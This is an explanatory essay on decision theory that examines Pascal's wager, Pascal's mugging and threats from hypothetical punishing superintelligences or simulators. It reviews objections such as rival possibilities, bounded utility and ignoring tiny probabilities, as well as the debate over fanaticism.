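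Some of Pascal's defenders similarly concede that the wager can't choose between religions, but claim that it at least shows we should believe in some god. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the Professor's God, and with a kind of Buddhism that has no god, in which people reach nirvana by clearing their minds and fail if they fill them with thoughts about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the infinite reward could come from a machine that gives people supreme pleasure whatever they believe.

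The guess about AI research has the same weakness, since Prinz's simulators would destroy us for succeeding at it. The superintelligences also have less of a shared interest than it seems, because each wants computing power for itself and would prefer its competitors to have none. Even if they all wanted people to do the same thing, none of them would necessarily punish people for not doing it.

The reply works better for the ordinary decency that Bostrom's simulators might reward, because it is hard to think why a simulator would punish it. So p1 is probably greater than p2 for this demand, and the many-gods objection is weakest against it.

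Simpler hypotheses might also deserve more belief, as George Schlesinger argued in defense of the wager. Solomonoff induction formalizes this idea by halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. If it took just one more digit to describe a superintelligence that punishes its helpers than one that punishes everyone else, p2 would be half of p1, and complying would have an expected gain of 500 in the example above.

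So one binary digit would settle the question. But nobody knows how to write either program, and their lengths would depend on the programming language. Changing which group the machine punishes might not make the program longer.

Jeff Jordan defends Pascal's wager by admitting only "genuine options", which excludes gods that strike people as bizarre or untraditional. *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (Saka 2001) argues that this restriction is hard to distinguish from prejudice. A story can become famous because it is frightening, so the fact that Roko's superintelligence is more famous than one that punishes donors doesn't show that it is more likely.

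Others would discard the improbable hypotheses before comparing the stakes under those that remain. But Pascal's argument was supposed to work even if God was improbable, and it is odd to discard a possibility for being unlikely when the stakes are that high. Someone who discards the rivals of Roko's superintelligence as too improbable would probably have to discard Roko's superintelligence as well.

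### Infinite stakes

If a superintelligence could punish somebody forever, the formula can no longer rank choices. In Pascal's wager, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe in God has the same infinite expected payoff as a believer. The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek concluded that this is also true of any act with some chance of leading to belief.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to brushing your teeth. You might go to heaven whether or not you brush them, so decision theory gives you no reason to prevent cavities. The same applies to punishments. Someone who gives all her money to a superintelligence's cause still has some chance of infinite torment, and so does someone who spends the day in bed. Both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation doesn't favor giving.

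Schlesinger and Jordan would add a rule that people should choose whichever option is most likely to bring the infinite reward. Duncan would get the same result by replacing infinity with a finite number large enough to make everything on Earth insignificant by comparison.

Hájek objected that giving salvation a finite value might start a bidding war, with each religion promising a better heaven than the last. Duncan answers that the number only represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good, and is not an exact quantity. This is a reasonable answer for heaven, but it won't work for a superintelligence that threatens a definite number of years of torment in a simulation, because anyone can describe another superintelligence that threatens more.

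### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The threat would be real only if our world were a simulation and the stranger were in touch with somebody outside it.

The arrows are a notation for extremely large numbers. 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 27, which is about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger, yet it takes only a few symbols to write. Under Solomonoff induction, the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of its description, so the probability falls far more slowly than the number of victims can rise. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point followed by enough zeros to match the length of the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying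 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives roughly 3^^^^3.

Yudkowsky would not have paid. He worried that an AI strictly following the arithmetic would pay, and he admitted he had no satisfactory explanation of why it shouldn't.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue and replaces the threat with a reward. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for more money tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and becomes more doubtful as the offers rise. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal for the probability that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16.

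The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, who values every extra happy day equally and doesn't mind risk. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair exchange. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18, and Pascal's expected gain in happy days is:

10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99

Pascal can't find a mistake in the mugger's argument, so he hands over his wallet. He mentions that he has begun to have doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that the offer doesn't involve any.

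The many-gods objection seems to apply to the mugger as well. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause enormous suffering outside our simulation. He types it anyway, because he has no reason to think it is more likely to cause suffering than to prevent it. Another commenter answered that the mugger has at least said what he will do, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky thought the objection worked against the original wager, since infinities are easy to cancel. With finite stakes, he said, even a tiny difference between the probabilities would dominate the decision once multiplied by 3^^^^3.

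Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, think that the objection does work. In their continuation of the dialogue, a stranger suggests to Pascal that if he keeps his wallet, some other being might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's keeping his promise, and he overlooked it only because the mugger had described just the rewards for handing the wallet over. Hiller and Hasan allow that the possibilities may not be equally likely in some objective sense, but they think this doesn't matter if Pascal has no reason to favour either side.

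They also think the mugger's offer is evidence against his claim to have powers. A being that could grant quadrillions of happy days would hardly bother with a wallet, whereas a thief would. If a thief without powers is a thousand times as likely to make such an offer as a being with powers, hearing the offer should make Pascal about a thousand times less confident that the powers are real.

That argument would also apply to anybody who claimed to be collecting money for the simulator. It doesn't apply to Roko's superintelligence, which does need help to come into existence. But a machine that doesn't exist yet hasn't promised anything, so we don't have even a promise like the mugger's as a reason to favor it over its rivals. We have only Roko's reasoning about what it might do, and much the same reasoning supports those rivals.

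### Bounded utility

Someone who doesn't trust the rival possibilities to cancel can change the calculation instead. One way is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose, for example, that a person counts n deaths as a loss of:

1,000,000 × n / (n + 1,000,000)

She counts one death as a loss of almost exactly 1 and a million deaths as a loss of 500,000. No number of deaths counts as a loss of a million. If she thinks the chance that Yudkowsky's mugger is telling the truth is one in 10 quadrillion, the expected loss from his threat is less than one ten-billionth of a death however many victims he names, so she can keep her five dollars.

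The same limit would protect her from threats of very long punishment. If no punishment can be worse than a loss of a million, and complying means a loss of 10, she can ignore any superintelligence whose chance of punishing her for refusing is below one in 100,000, whether or not it has rivals.

The limit also makes her almost indifferent to the size of very large disasters. The formula counts a billion deaths as a loss of about 999,001 and a trillion deaths as a loss of about 999,999. The difference is 998, so the deaths of 999 billion more people matter to her about as much as the first thousand deaths. With a higher limit, this problem would arise only in larger disasters, but she would be more vulnerable to threats. If the limit were a trillion, she could safely ignore a superintelligence only if the chance were below one in 100 billion.

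### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero without changing the stakes. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox.

In the paradox, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She gets $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings, because the prize doubles each time its probability halves. If the game is capped at 1,000,001 tosses, the expected winnings are $1,000,001, and somebody who maximizes expected money should be willing to pay a million dollars to play. But she would get her million back only if the first nineteen tosses were all tails, about once in 524,000 games.

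Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues from cases like this that people who maximize expected utility will, with high probability, end up needlessly poor and close to death. He recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for doing this: our evidence is usually too coarse to provide definite probabilities for very improbable outcomes. This reason applies better to the threat from a superintelligence than to the St. Petersburg game, where we know the chance of nineteen tails exactly.

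Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who ignore small probabilities will make different decisions depending on how they describe the world. Suppose somebody ignores anything less likely than one in a million. She thinks ten kinds of superintelligence might punish her for refusing, each with a chance of one in two million. She ignores them all if she considers them separately, but if she considers them together, the chance that one of them will punish her is five in a million, and she has to take it seriously.

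Hiller and Hasan's mugger makes the same point using a punch as his example. He might hit Pascal in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or ten seconds plus two quadrillionths, and so on. Each possibility has a negligible probability, but Pascal should obviously step back.

Barrington also points out that someone who treats small risks as zero won't care whether they get larger or smaller, provided that they stay below the threshold. Such a person wouldn't pay a penny to reduce the chance of losing everything from one in two million to one in two billion. They might not wear a seat belt on a short drive either, although they could avoid this result by considering the risk over a lifetime of driving. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts the lifetime risk as a reason to wear a seat belt, but denies that this reasoning justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance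 of something vast.

### Lower probabilities for larger claims

Pascal could instead have judged the mugger less likely to be honest as the promised reward rose, as the philosopher Peter Baumann proposed. If that probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows, a bigger promise never raises the offer's expected value.

Hiller and Hasan work through an example. Their Pascal puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at:

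1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000))

This probability is about one in a billion for a single day. For any number of days, the expected gain is less than a millionth of a day, so the mugger can't win by raising his offer. Instead he introduces his boss, who says that if the mugger was going to promise x days, 2^x other muggers are silently promising the same. The expected gain is now unlimited. Pascal can choose a new formula that falls faster, but the mugger complains that Pascal is only choosing it to avoid paying, and Pascal has to agree.

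*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, gives a simpler objection to Baumann. The mugger would use the same magic to provide any reward, so whether he can deliver depends on whether he has the magic, which has little to do with how much he promises. This objection is serious when the threat comes from a simulator. If a simulator can torment somebody for a year, it can probably torment her for a million years by leaving the program running. A million years is less likely than one, because the simulator might get bored or run out of resources, but we have no reason to think it is a million times less likely.

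Robin Hanson suggested another way to link the probability to the stakes. Suppose a mugger really can kill N people, and one person decides whether to pay him. A randomly chosen person in that world has only about a one in N chance of being the one who decides. The probability that the threat is real therefore falls in proportion to the number of potential victims.

Yudkowsky later pointed out that someone who reasoned like this would have to keep rejecting any theory that gave her such influence, even if she had what would otherwise be overwhelming evidence for it. Hanson's suggestion also may not help against a superintelligence that threatens only the person who disobeys it, because her decision then affects only herself.

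### The case for fanaticism

All these remedies are ways to avoid fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of something sufficiently valuable is better than the certainty of something modest. *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses the example of a utopia. Fanaticism implies that we should give up a certain utopia, however good, for a chance of something better, however small, if the better thing is good enough.

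Most people find this hard to accept. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends it, partly because a persuasive series of steps leads to it. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* illustrates the steps with a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives her a 99.9% chance of ten years. This looks like a very good trade, so she accepts. He then offers her a hundred years with a probability 99.9% as great as before, and she accepts again. After 50,000 such trades, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years of happy life but less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any of them, so she will almost certainly die that night.

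Beckstead and Thomas conclude that we must choose between three unattractive views. We can be reckless and accept every trade. We can be timid and, at some point, refuse a very slightly lower chance of a prize however much larger the prize is. Or we can hold that each ticket was better than the one before, but that the last was not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

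People who limit their utilities or ignore small probabilities are timid. With the example's threshold of one in a million, someone would care a great deal about a prize if its probability were slightly above the threshold, and not at all about a far better prize if its probability were slightly below. The same choice arises with bad outcomes. A reckless person would accept a serious loss for certain to avoid a minute chance of a bad enough punishment, and a timid person would eventually stop caring how bad the punishment was.

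Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let distant and unrelated events affect their decisions. Under the formula for bounded utility, for example, a thousand deaths are a loss of about 999 if nobody else has died, but only about 250 if a million people have already died on the other side of the galaxy. A person who applied the formula to every death in the universe would need to know how many people had died elsewhere before deciding how much effort to put into a rescue. She could count only the deaths she might prevent, but then she would need some other justification for the limit.

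Fanaticism has serious defenders, and nobody has found a way to reject it without drawbacks. But a fanatic needn't appease Roko's superintelligence. Because she cares about tiny probabilities of vast harm, she must consider that appeasing one machine may make another more likely to harm her. She would also have to compare the threat with every other tiny chance of a vast gain or loss, including those involving religions, muggers and undiscovered physics. We have no reason to expect that a superintelligence's demands would outweigh the rest.

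### Risks that we can estimate

None of this is a reason to ignore a danger just because it would be enormous. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, also called *Pascal's mugging*, warns that people sometimes use the term for any problem with very high stakes, when it should apply only if the probability is also very small. A 1% chance of disaster is not small in this sense, and engineers spend a lot of money to prevent accidents that are much less likely.

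Many people who work on AI safety think there is a 10% chance or more that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. They might be badly wrong, but anyone who thinks so should dispute their evidence instead of comparing them to Pascal. The comparison would be fairer if they said that their work had a one in a sextillion chance of making any difference but was still worth doing because septillions of people might live in the future.

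Rival possibilities don't cancel out ordinary risks either. Hiller and Hasan point out that driving a car might make the climate slightly better or slightly worse, but worse is more likely, so we have a reason not to drive needlessly. We can judge which is more likely because we know enough about greenhouse gases, but we know nothing comparable about whether a simulator would prefer us to build a superintelligence or to ban it.

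The chance that we are simulated differs from the chance that obeying a simulator would help us. Anyone who agrees with Chalmers that the first is 25% or more can't dismiss the simulation hypothesis as a Pascal's mugging. But suppose the chance is 25% and one simulator in a thousand would punish us for refusing a particular demand. The chance of that punishment is then one in 4,000. If the punishment would be a loss of 1,000 and complying would be a loss of 10, the expected benefit of complying is only 0.25, even if no simulator would punish us for obeying.

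If the punishment is a loss of a million, the expected benefit rises to 250, and a probability of one in 4,000 is too large to round down to zero. The answer then depends on what share of simulators would punish us for complying. If that share is also one in a thousand, the benefit disappears. We have no evidence about either share.
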